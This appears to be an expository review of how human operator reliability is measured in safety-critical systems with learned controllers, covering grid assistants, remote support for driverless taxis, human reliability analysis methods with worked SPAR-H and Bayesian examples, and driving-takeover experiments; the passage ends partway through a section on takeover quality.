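# Measuring human operator performance in human-in-the-loop safety-critical control systems

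## The human operator in a learning-based control system

In a human-in-the-loop control system, a person and an automatic controller run the system together. Chemical plants, power grids, aircraft and driverless cars depend on these systems, and a mistake in one can injure people or black out a city. The *operator* is the person who approves, supervises, shares or takes over control, from a cockpit, a control room or a remote site. Regulators often count on the operator as a safeguard. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. How much protection this gives depends on how reliably people do the job, which researchers in psychology, control engineering and reliability analysis have spent decades trying to measure.

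### The control loop, and what learning changes

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures the state of the *plant*, which is the thing being controlled, such as a reactor vessel, an aircraft or a transmission network. A controller uses the measurement to compute a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a rudder or a circuit breaker, carries out the command. The plant's state then changes, and the cycle repeats. In a conventional design, engineers themselves write the rule that computes the command from the measurement. With a model of the plant and limits on the disturbances, they can often prove properties of that rule, for instance that the pressure in a vessel will never exceed a given value.

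A *learning-based controller* learns all or part of its control law from data. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program tries actions (usually in a simulator), receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its parameters to increase the reward. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the terms of this field to those of control theory. The plant is the "environment", the controller is the "agent", the control law is the "policy", and the aim is to maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost. The control loop is the same, but the policy is now typically a neural network. Although an engineer can read every parameter, the parameters interact in such complicated ways that the network is effectively a black box to its user.

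That matters most where the required reliability is very high. For civil aircraft avionics, Hobbs and Li put the requirement at a catastrophic fault rate on the order of 10⁻⁹. Testing alone can hardly establish a rate that low. A thousand independent trials without a failure would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

An experiment on a small simulated power grid shows that a learned controller can behave in ways its developers did not expect. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them. They trained it on a single week of supply and demand, the one with the worst overload, then tested it on 1,000 other weeks. The agent kept the grid running in 965 of them and failed every attempt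 in the other 35. The count of 965 is generous because the agent's choices are partly random and a week counted as a success if any of its 14 or more attempts succeeded. In some of the 35 failed weeks, the grid would have kept running if the agent had done nothing. Training on a different week could drastically lower the success rate.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such an agent could not be dependable enough to control a grid autonomously. They proposed that it suggest actions for operators to verify.

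### Four arrangements

Engineers commonly distinguish between a human *in* the loop, who must approve every action; a human *on* the loop, who supervises while the machine acts; and a human *out of* the loop. Dividing the field by the operator's task is useful for measuring performance because the task determines what counts as an error.

| Arrangement | What the operator must do | Missed problem | Late action | Wrong action | Unneeded intervention |
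|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves recommendations | Check each proposal, then confirm or reject it | Overlooks the fault in a proposal | Confirms after the chance to act has passed | Confirms a harmful option | Rejects a sound proposal |
| Monitors and takes over | Watch continuously and be ready to act | Does not notice that the controller is failing | Takes control too late | Takes control and makes things worse | Takes control from a controller that was coping |
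| Shares control | Steer the same machine as the algorithm | Does not notice a hazard or an automatic command | Yields or corrects too late | Works against a correct command | Switches off an algorithm that was right |
| Helps several machines remotely | Answer requests as they arrive | Overlooks a hazard on the screen | Answers after a long wait | Gives a false answer | Holds back a machine that could safely go on |

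*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak et al., 2023) describes a power-grid assistant from the Austrian company enliteAI. It is a clear case of approval, because nothing happens on the grid until the operator confirms an action. One program monitors the grid for problems, such as a line about to exceed its thermal limit. When it detects one, a learned policy guides a tree search, which simulates sequences of switching actions and explores the promising ones further. The operator receives the best candidates as a ranked list. The operator can test each one in a load-flow simulation, which computes the power on every line, and can check whether the grid would still survive the loss of any one component. The assistant produces its list in less than three seconds, and the operator has between a few minutes and several hours to act,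 so nearly all the available time is left for the human check. The system has run only on a simulated grid.

Fuxjäger and colleagues had a learned agent plan switching actions for one forecast and then changed the wind output, for instance by raising or lowering all of it by 10%. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share were much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the paper describes as potentially disastrous. The test covered four arbitrary wind changes and left out the adjustments to power stations that would normally accompany switching. An operator reviewing such actions therefore has to find the rare bad one among mostly good ones. *Over-reliance* means accepting an output of the algorithm that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. An operator can easily avoid either error by making more of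 the other.

Live control rooms have so far moved more cautiously. The grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of options rather than a single recommendation, which its designers hope will limit both kinds of misplaced reliance. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions screens its options with fast load-flow calculations, so it is not a learned controller. Operators use it to plan a day ahead (*Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026), which also spares them the worst time pressure. Newer assistants that use language models tend to keep the same division of labour. One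 of them, GAIA, leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, according to the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026).

The operator may instead monitor the system and take over when needed, as in a car with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person sits behind the wheel. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, states in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the driver must continuously monitor the car and be ready to take control at any time. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is another example despite its name, since it still requires constant human supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The *takeover time*, measured from a request or a failure to the operator's first effective control action, must be shorter than the *time budget*, the time available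 before the situation can no longer be saved. The action must also be the right one, and for that the driver needs *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of the system's present state, what it means and what will happen next.

In shared control, a person and an algorithm control the same machine. Hobbs and Li examine one example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System of the F-16 fighter. The pilot flies while the system tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Its designers ranked avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third, so it acts later than a human pilot would. It entered service in 2014 and had been credited with saving 13 pilots by the time Hobbs and Li wrote. It contains no machine learning, but it is a *safety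 filter*, a component that changes a command from a human or an algorithm only when the command would lead to an unsafe state. The same design could filter the commands of a neural network. The pilot's task is to keep flying and to let the recovery finish. Pilots' trust in the system is fragile; in one study, a pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

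Waymo's taxis have no driver, but people assist them remotely. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these agents answer specific requests from the driving software and do not watch the cars continuously. The software can use or discard their advice. About 70 agents are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

Two incidents show this arrangement failing in different ways. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The software prompted a remote agent to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. No crash occurred. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*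 (2026). If they hold, the agent's answer turned a safe state into an unsafe one, and the software's ability to reject advice did not prevent it.

The other incident involved delayed responses. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm, and the car waits for the answer. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions. The company's later filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among 829 vehicles. Waymo stresses that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of these, so the number does not measure late answers. At least three cars hindered emergency services and one ambulance lost 40 minutes,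 according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. A surge in requests can cause delays even when agents answer each one correctly, and it also raises their *workload*, the share of mental capacity that the task uses.

The overall failure rate of remote agents is unknown. The usual measure is the *human error probability*, the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. News reports and investigations document some of the errors, but the number of opportunities is unavailable because all seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

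### Bainbridge's argument

Adding a human operator to an automatic system may not make it safer. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, which is largely the handling of rare and difficult abnormal conditions. The automation also takes over the routine work on which the operator used to practise. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner, overshooting the target and then correcting the overshoot. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, the operator then needs more skill than average.

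Operators also lose track of the current state of the process, or never learn it. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automatic control has not had that time and must decide with minimal information. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift until the drift is beyond control.

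Monitoring for problems is no easier. Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance experiments of the time that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

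Bainbridge's paper makes an argument, mainly about the process industries, and contains few numbers, but the argument has held up. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reviews later accidents that fit it and cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Of the four arrangements, the argument applies most strongly to monitoring. It also applies to approval, since Bainbridge noted that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in working out solutions. It applies less to a pilot with collision avoidance, who still flies the aircraft and keeps most of the skill. Remote agents get plenty of practice at answering questions, but they come to each scene without having built up the knowledge of it that she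 thought essential.

Sterz and colleagues raise a similar concern from the perspective of philosophy and law. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if the person has the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. As an example of lost self-control, they describe someone whose mind wanders because overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull. They also cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and they call the research results mixed. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect problems, but only measurement can show how serious they are and whom they affect.

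### A distribution and a bound

One difficulty in measurement is that researchers describe people and algorithms with different kinds of numbers. If 50 drivers take over from a failing controller in a simulator, their takeover times will differ, and the same driver's time will vary from day to day. The result is a *distribution*, which a researcher can summarize by its median, the time within which 95% of drivers took over, or the probability P(*T* > *B*) that the takeover time *T* exceeds the time budget *B*. All these figures change with *performance shaping factors*, which are conditions such as stress, time pressure or interface quality that raise or lower the human error probability.

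For an algorithm, engineers often prefer a *bound*. *Worst-case analysis* calculates the most harmful behaviour possible within stated limits on disturbances and inputs. If *W* is the set of disturbances and *h*(*w*) is the highest line load that disturbance *w* can produce, engineers try to prove that *h*(*w*) ≤ *L* for every *w* in *W*. A proof covers every disturbance in the set, however improbable, but none outside it. For example, a bound for wind errors of up to 10% does not apply to an error of 25%.

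Typical and worst-case figures can differ widely even for a simple communication link. May Mobility, a driverless-car company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that the one-way delay between car and remote agent was typically 100 to 140 milliseconds and at worst 500. Several other companies supplied only an average. The gap is wider for a human operator, who may fall asleep or press the wrong button, because the only credible worst case is disaster. A bound that allows for everything an operator might do must therefore assume that the operator contributes nothing to safety. An average over many operators is also inadequate because it hides individual failures.

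Turning the algorithm's performance into a distribution does not remove the problem. The 965 successes in 1,000 weeks came from a particular set of weeks, and a stormier set might have produced fewer. An operator's average error rate also covers both easy and hard situations, but the operator is needed most when the algorithm has failed. The relevant measure is therefore the *conditional failure probability*, the probability that the operator fails in situations where the algorithm has failed. It may be much higher than the average error rate, since a situation that is confusing for a neural network, such as a dark junction or a half-hidden school bus, can also be confusing for a person.

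## Estimating the probability of operator error

Serious errors are rare and the opportunities for them mostly go unrecorded, so engineers usually can't find a human error probability by counting errors. Instead, they estimate it using a family of methods called *human reliability analysis*. Most of these methods come from nuclear power, because a nuclear plant's risk model must include failure probabilities for control room operators as well as for pumps and valves.

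### From a task to a probability

The starting point is a *human failure event*, an operator's failure to do something that the risk model counts on. Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor has stopped. The operator must notice the alarm, work out that a valve has closed, and open a bypass before the vessel overheats. An analyst would estimate the chance of failure in five steps (the numbers here are only illustrative):

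1. Divide the task into the points at which the operator could fail: noticing, diagnosing and acting.
2. Give each one a base error probability, meaning its error rate under ordinary conditions. Say 0.003 for noticing, 0.01 for diagnosing and 0.001 for acting.
3. Adjust for performance shaping factors. If dozens of other alarms are sounding, the analyst might multiply the probability of missing this one by 10, to 0.03.
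4. Account for dependence. If one failure makes a later failure more likely, raise the later probability.
5. Combine. If any single failure defeats the task, and the failures are independent, the overall probability is one minus the product of the success probabilities: 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.04.

Accounting for dependence between people's errors can change the estimated probability more than any other step. Suppose a colleague who checks the operator's diagnosis independently would miss an error with probability *N* = 0.01. The same colleague will miss it more often after hearing the operator explain the wrong diagnosis. THERP, the oldest of the methods described below, has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed.

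| Dependence | Probability of the second failure | With *N* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

If the operator's diagnosis is wrong 1 time in 100 and a colleague's independent check fails equally often, both fail 1 time in 10,000. With high dependence between them, both fail about 1 time in 200, which is fifty times as often. Even with low dependence, the probability that the colleague also fails when the operator is wrong is at least 0.05, however good the colleague is.

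The analyst has to choose the level of dependence between two tasks. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly et al., 2011) advises considering whether the same crew does both tasks, how close together they are in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. It also warns against copying THERP's rules uncritically, because THERP applies them to small subtasks such as pressing buttons, whereas dependence between whole failure events comes mainly from mindset. An operator who misunderstands the situation during one task is likely to carry that misunderstanding into the next.

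### Four methods compared

The standard form of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. The analyst breaks a task into subtasks as small as reading one meter or turning one switch, looks up the error probability for each in the handbook's tables, and combines the probabilities in an event tree, a diagram that branches at every possible failure. A reviewer can trace every number, but the analysis is slow.

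HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a British method from the 1980s. The analyst assigns the whole task, without dividing it into small steps, to one of nine generic types, each with a base probability of error, and then picks "error-producing conditions" from a list. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of that effect is present. A shortage of time, for example, can raise the probability by a factor of up to 11. If the analyst thinks 40% of that effect is present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and a routine task with a base probability of 0.02 rises to 0.10.

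SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act, so Whaley and colleagues recommend including both diagnosis and action unless the risk model already treats them separately. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes.

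The NRC's newer method is IDHEAS-ECA, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*. The crew can fail by running out of time, with probability *P*ₜ, or by making an error despite having enough time, with probability *P*c. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*ₜ)(1 − *P*c). For *P*c, the analyst considers five mental and team processes: detection, understanding, decision making, action and coordination between teams. The method largely adds the effects of its factors, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Multipliers of 2, 5 and 10 would combine to 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 15 under an additive rule, compared with 100 under SPAR-H.

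| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | A detailed list of subtasks, table values, shaping factors, dependence levels | An error probability for each subtask and, through the event tree, for the task |
| HEART | One generic task type, error-producing conditions, and a judgement from 0 to 1 of how far each applies | One error probability for the whole task |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, action or both; ratings of eight factors; a dependence level | One error probability for the failure event |
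| IDHEAS-ECA | Time needed and time available, the mental processes involved, the state of many influencing factors | A probability of running out of time and a probability of other failure, combined into one |

The time part of IDHEAS-ECA can be used to calculate P(*T* > *B*), the chance of exceeding the time budget. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's guidance recommends a lognormal distribution for the time needed, so the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The paper fixes the spread of that curve, σ, at 0.28. Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes and has 15. The margin is ln(15/10) / 0.28, or about 1.45 standard deviations, and the chance of running out of time is about 7%. With 20 minutes available, it falls to 0.7%. If a clumsy interface raises the median from 10 minutes to 13, the chance with 15 minutes available rises from 7% to about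 30%.

### A SPAR-H calculation

In one version of the overheating reactor example, several alarms disagree, the fault has more than one cause, and the operator has to gather the relevant readings from badly labelled screens. The analyst rates stress as high, the diagnosis as highly complex and the interface as poor. The 2005 SPAR-H manual, by Gertman and colleagues, assigns these ratings multipliers of 2, 5 and 10. The other five factors keep their nominal multiplier of 1.

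Simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 1.0, so the operator would be certain to fail. That is hard to believe of three bad but survivable conditions, and a slightly worse rating would push the "probability" above 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction formula, in which *M* is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = (base × *M*) / (base × (*M* − 1) + 1)

With a base probability of 0.01 and *M* = 100, the formula gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. The formula is easier to understand as multiplying the odds of failure by *M*. A probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying these by 100 gives 100 to 99, a probability of about 0.50. However large the odds become, the probability stays below 1.

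If high stress is the only factor affecting the opening of the bypass, the probability that the operator fails at this action is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The probability of failing at the diagnosis, the action or both is 0.5025 + 0.002 − (0.5025 × 0.002), or about 0.50. Nearly all of this risk comes from the diagnosis, so clearer screens could reduce it far more than easier valve controls, which would have almost no effect.

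The result depends on when the analyst applies the correction, and published instructions differ on this. Under the manual, the analyst applies it whenever three or more factors are worse than nominal, which gives 0.50 here. Whaley and colleagues apply it only if simple multiplication gives more than 1. In this example the product is exactly 1.0, so an analyst who followed their guidance literally would treat failure as certain. Both rules can give odd results. Under the guidance, raising the stress from high to extreme, with a multiplier of 5, brings the product to 2.5, which triggers the correction and lowers the answer from 1.0 to 0.72. Under the manual, complexity and a poor interface alone give 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 without correction. Adding high stress triggers the correction, and the answer stays at 0.50. Applying the correction in every case would avoid both problems, giving 0.34 for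 two factors, 0.50 for three and 0.72 with extreme stress.

Analysts have more room to disagree about the ratings than about the arithmetic. Whaley and colleagues warn particularly against double counting. If the operator is under stress only because the screens are poor, the analyst should count the screens and leave stress at nominal. They say the same of time and complexity, since a complex task also takes longer. They advise rating a factor as harmful only if it affects performance independently, and as nominal when information is lacking. The advice is sensible, but two careful analysts could follow it and still disagree about whether the stress in this example has a separate cause.

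### Data, and what to do without errors

The SPAR-H multipliers rest partly on judgement. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced them to THERP and other sources, with expert judgement used where no error rates were available. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on experts among the field's main limitations.

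Simulator databases are the most direct remedy. The NRC's database, SACADA, uses the training sessions that licensed crews have to attend anyway. Instructors record how a crew performed on each training objective and what conditions it faced. HuREX, a Korean framework, collects data from both simulators and real plant events. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, report that its analysts estimate error probabilities with techniques that include logistic regression. In that technique, the log of the odds of an error is a weighted sum of the conditions:

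ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

If *x*₁ is 1 when the interface is poor and 0 otherwise, a poor interface multiplies the odds of an error by e^β₁. SPAR-H's correction formula also multiplies the odds, so a database could in principle supply measured values for the multipliers that experts had to guess. Crews in a simulator may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift because they expect trouble, but the number of trials is a more basic limit.

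Most crews get most tasks right, so a database often records no errors on a given task. The observed error rate is then zero, but this does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true error probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. One error in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. If each trial is a half-hour scenario, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours of crew time.

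The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials with the same operator are not. Suppose 30 operators do 100 trials each, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The 3,000 trials then count as about 500 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error probability is 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Adding operators lowers this bound much more than adding trials for each operator.

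Analysts can use a Bayesian update to estimate error rates from small samples. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what is believable before the trials, and revises it with the observed errors. A convenient prior for error rates is the beta distribution, whose two parameters act like imaginary data of *a* errors and *b* successes. After *k* real errors in *n* trials, the new estimate is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

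SPAR-H's base value of 0.01 for diagnosis can serve as the starting estimate. A weak prior with this mean might have *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 49.5, equivalent to 50 imaginary trials, while a strong one might have *a* = 5 and *b* = 495, equivalent to 500. The same evidence would shift the weak prior's mean much more.

| Evidence | Observed rate | Estimate with weak prior | Estimate with strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
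| None yet | – | 1% | 1% |
| 0 errors in 200 trials | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 7 errors in 14 trials | 50% | 12% | 2.3% |

With no errors in 200 trials, the weak prior also gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.8%. This is lower than the 1.5% from the 3/*n* rule entirely because of the prior. In the last row, half the crews fail, but an analyst with great confidence in the handbook still reports an error probability of 2.3%. A Bayesian estimate of operator error is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports how many imaginary trials went into the prior.

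### Testing the predictions on real crews

The largest test of whether the methods predict real performance is the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that 14 licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project's laboratory in Norway, and that 13 teams of analysts took part. Without knowing how the crews had done, the analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each action and which conditions would cause the difficulty. An independent group of experts then compared the predictions with what happened.

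The comparison covered nine actions in a steam generator tube rupture and four in a loss of feedwater, according to the NRC. In a tube rupture, radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam circuit, and the crew has to find and isolate the leak. In a loss of feedwater accident, the steam generators no longer receive the water that carries the heat away.

The predictions did not match the crews' performance well. The conference paper *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that they underestimated failure in one accident scenario and overestimated it in another, and that the scatter between calculation and experiment was "close to three digits", or nearly a factor of 1,000. A range that wide around a central estimate of 0.01 would run from about 0.0003, where the operator almost never fails, to 0.3, where the operator fails almost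 one time in three.

Results from 14 crews can expose some wrong predictions much better than others. If an analyst predicts a failure probability of 1%, the chance that two or more of the 14 crews fail is under 1%, so two failures would be strong evidence against the prediction. But if no crew fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still 19%, so the result is consistent with predictions of both 10% and 0.01%. The study could show that an analyst was far too optimistic about a hard action, but it could provide little evidence about whether the very low probabilities predicted for easy actions were right, and safety cases often rely on those low probabilities.

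Some of the scatter came from the analysts. The same conference paper reports that the depth of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance on how to study a scenario before assigning numbers. The first study was poorly suited to separating the analyst's effect from the method's, because when two teams using different methods disagree, either the methods or the teams may be responsible.

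The NRC supported a second study partly to address such limitations. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared predictions with the performance of crews on a US plant's simulator, and this time several teams applied the same method. The NRC reports significant agreement between the findings of the two studies. The results held on another simulator with other crews, but they mostly show weaknesses in the methods. A human error probability from a single analyst deserves little trust. Having a second team repeat the analysis independently is a cheap way to find out how much of the number is personal judgement.

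### Old base rates in new control rooms

Another objection is that the base rates come from control rooms that are disappearing. THERP's 1983 table for reading displays has one entry for digital indicators of that era and seven for analogue meters. An operator today may have to find a value by clicking through several layers of screens, which allows errors that were not possible with a panel of dials. SPAR-H is easier to apply to newer control rooms because its factors do not refer to particular devices, but its numbers derive partly from THERP.

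These methods are even harder to apply when an AI advises the operator. Suppose an operator approves switching plans from a learned grid assistant, and most of the plans are good but a few are dangerous. SPAR-H has no factor for advice. The closest is the interface, which according to Whaley and colleagues includes the adequacy of software. An analyst who thinks the assistant generally helps could rate the interface as good, with a multiplier of 0.5, and get an error probability of 0.005. Another could treat a dangerous recommendation as a misleading indication, use the manual's multiplier of 50, and get 0.5. The estimates differ by a factor of 100, mainly because the first fits an average recommendation and the second fits a bad one. Only the second estimates the conditional failure probability, and no base rate in these methods comes from operators in that position.

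Recent replies to the objection focus on digital screens. Two come from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing that tries to replace expert judgement with measurements of the interface and of how people use it. In both studies, people followed written procedures on a simulated nuclear control panel. The computer displayed values but made no recommendations, so the results do not extend to AI advice.

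InSight-R, the 2025 framework, uses software that logs every click and cursor movement and matches them to a map of the interface, in which each button or reading is a node. It then flags paths through the map on which people made errors or took unusually long. Any procedure step that uses an element on a flagged path becomes a candidate human failure event. The framework also scores the interface by how many elements compete with the target, how many have confusingly similar names, and how far the cursor has to travel. A small neural network converts these scores into the interface rating that IDHEAS-ECA requires. The analyst still needs IDHEAS-ECA to turn this rating into an error probability.

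Xiao and colleagues tested InSight-R on six graduate students, who worked through five scenarios of four to seven steps each and produced about three hours of data. The experimenters offered a prize to the fastest student in order to provoke errors. The best argument for the approach is that the logs picked out some steps that looked easy and that experts would probably have overlooked. The other results are weaker. Only seven of the 12 paths on which errors occurred were among the slower ones, which is weak evidence that slowness predicts error. The students ticked off each step on a card and skipped none, but six people and five short scenarios amount to at most 210 steps. By the 3/*n* rule, even 210 independent steps without an omission would be consistent with an omission rate as high as 1.4%. The neural network's ratings were right 87.5% of the time on average, with a range of 62.5%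 to 100% across five small test sets. The network is meant to replace expert judgement, but it has so far learned to imitate it, because experts supplied the correct answers.

The 2026 reply predicts how long an action will take. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, base their model on ACT-R, a theory that describes thinking as a sequence of stages for seeing, deciding and moving. Their formula adds a time for each stage and one for the combined effect of clutter and confusing names:

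*T* = *K*ᵥ × *E* × (1 + *S*) + *f*ₐ + *f*_b × log₂(*D*/50 + 1) + *K*c × *S* + α × *S* × *E*

*E* is the number of elements on the screen, *S* is the share of element pairs with similar names, and *D* is the distance the cursor travels, in pixels. The first term represents visual search, the next two movement, the fourth the decision, and the last the combined effect. The remaining symbols are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for students and experienced operators and for easy, moderate and hard tasks. They fitted the constants on 70% of 548 successful trials and tested them on the rest. The average prediction error for a step was 3.17 seconds, and the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.66, so the model accounted for a little under half of the variation between steps.

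The fitted constants cast doubt on the psychological interpretation. For an experienced operator on a typical hard task, with about 13 elements on screen and 795 pixels to travel, the formula predicts roughly 12 seconds, including about 10.5 for movement. Moving a mouse that far normally takes a second or two. The movement term must include time that people spend searching or thinking, and in four of the six groups the constant for deciding is at the lowest value the researchers allowed. The model may still be useful for predicting times, but a designer should hesitate to conclude from it that moving buttons closer together would save 10 seconds.

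The test was also easier than the one a designer would need, because the researchers divided trials at random within each group and the same procedure steps could appear in both the fitting and the test data. Predictions for a screen nobody has used yet could be less accurate. Leaving out unsuccessful trials also excludes the people who got lost, whose times matter most for safety.

Moderate errors in predicted time can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. The model's predictions were off by more than 5 seconds for 14 of the 69 steps. In the worst underestimate for students, the model predicted 15.7 seconds, but the students averaged 25.3. If both times are treated as medians of lognormal distributions with the spread of 0.28 from IDHEAS-ECA, and 25 seconds are available, the chance of running out of time is about 5% based on the predicted time and about 52% based on the observed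 time.

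## Measuring the takeover of control

Researchers who study cars can measure how long an operator needs to respond, which control-room analysts usually have to estimate. They can do this because a takeover in a car lasts only seconds and a simulator can repeat the same event for dozens of drivers. Their experiments provide the most direct data on P(*T* > *B*), the probability that an operator exceeds the time budget. They also show that a driver can respond within the budget and still handle the situation badly.

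### One run of an experiment

Most of these experiments simulate "Level 3" automation, in which the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover. *Highly automated driving* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The car drives itself on a simulated road while the participant reads a text on a side screen. When the car meets a situation that it cannot manage, it shows an alert and plays an audio prompt, and the participant has eight seconds to regain control. Researchers record the run as a sequence of events:

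| Event | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Automated phase | How long the car has driven without needing the driver |
| Distracting task | The type of task, and whether it occupies the eyes or the hands |
| Request or unannounced failure | The moment at which the clock starts |
| First glance | When the eyes return to the road |
| Hands on controls | When a hand touches the wheel or a foot reaches a pedal |
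| First effective action | When the driver turns the wheel by more than 2° or presses the brake by more than 10% |
| Stabilisation | When speed and lane position settle |

Takeover time runs from the third event to the sixth, but its end point differs between studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review in *Human Factors*, use the steering and brake thresholds above. They reject hand contact with the wheel as the end point because its timing hardly varies between scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. In *Highly automated driving*, participants could regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Someone can push a button without having understood the road ahead, so a takeover time that ends with a button press doesn't measure the same thing as one that ends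 with a steering movement.

Even a steering movement is an incomplete sign of readiness. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates. Many drivers make their first steering movement long before their visual attention to the road returns to the level of ordinary manual driving, which can take 15 seconds or more.

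### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Researchers also measure the quality of the takeover after the driver's first action. *Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Its minimum during the run shows how close the driver came to a crash. Peak acceleration, forwards or sideways, shows how hard the driver braked or swerved. Lane deviation, measured for example as the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane, shows how far the car strayed from its path.

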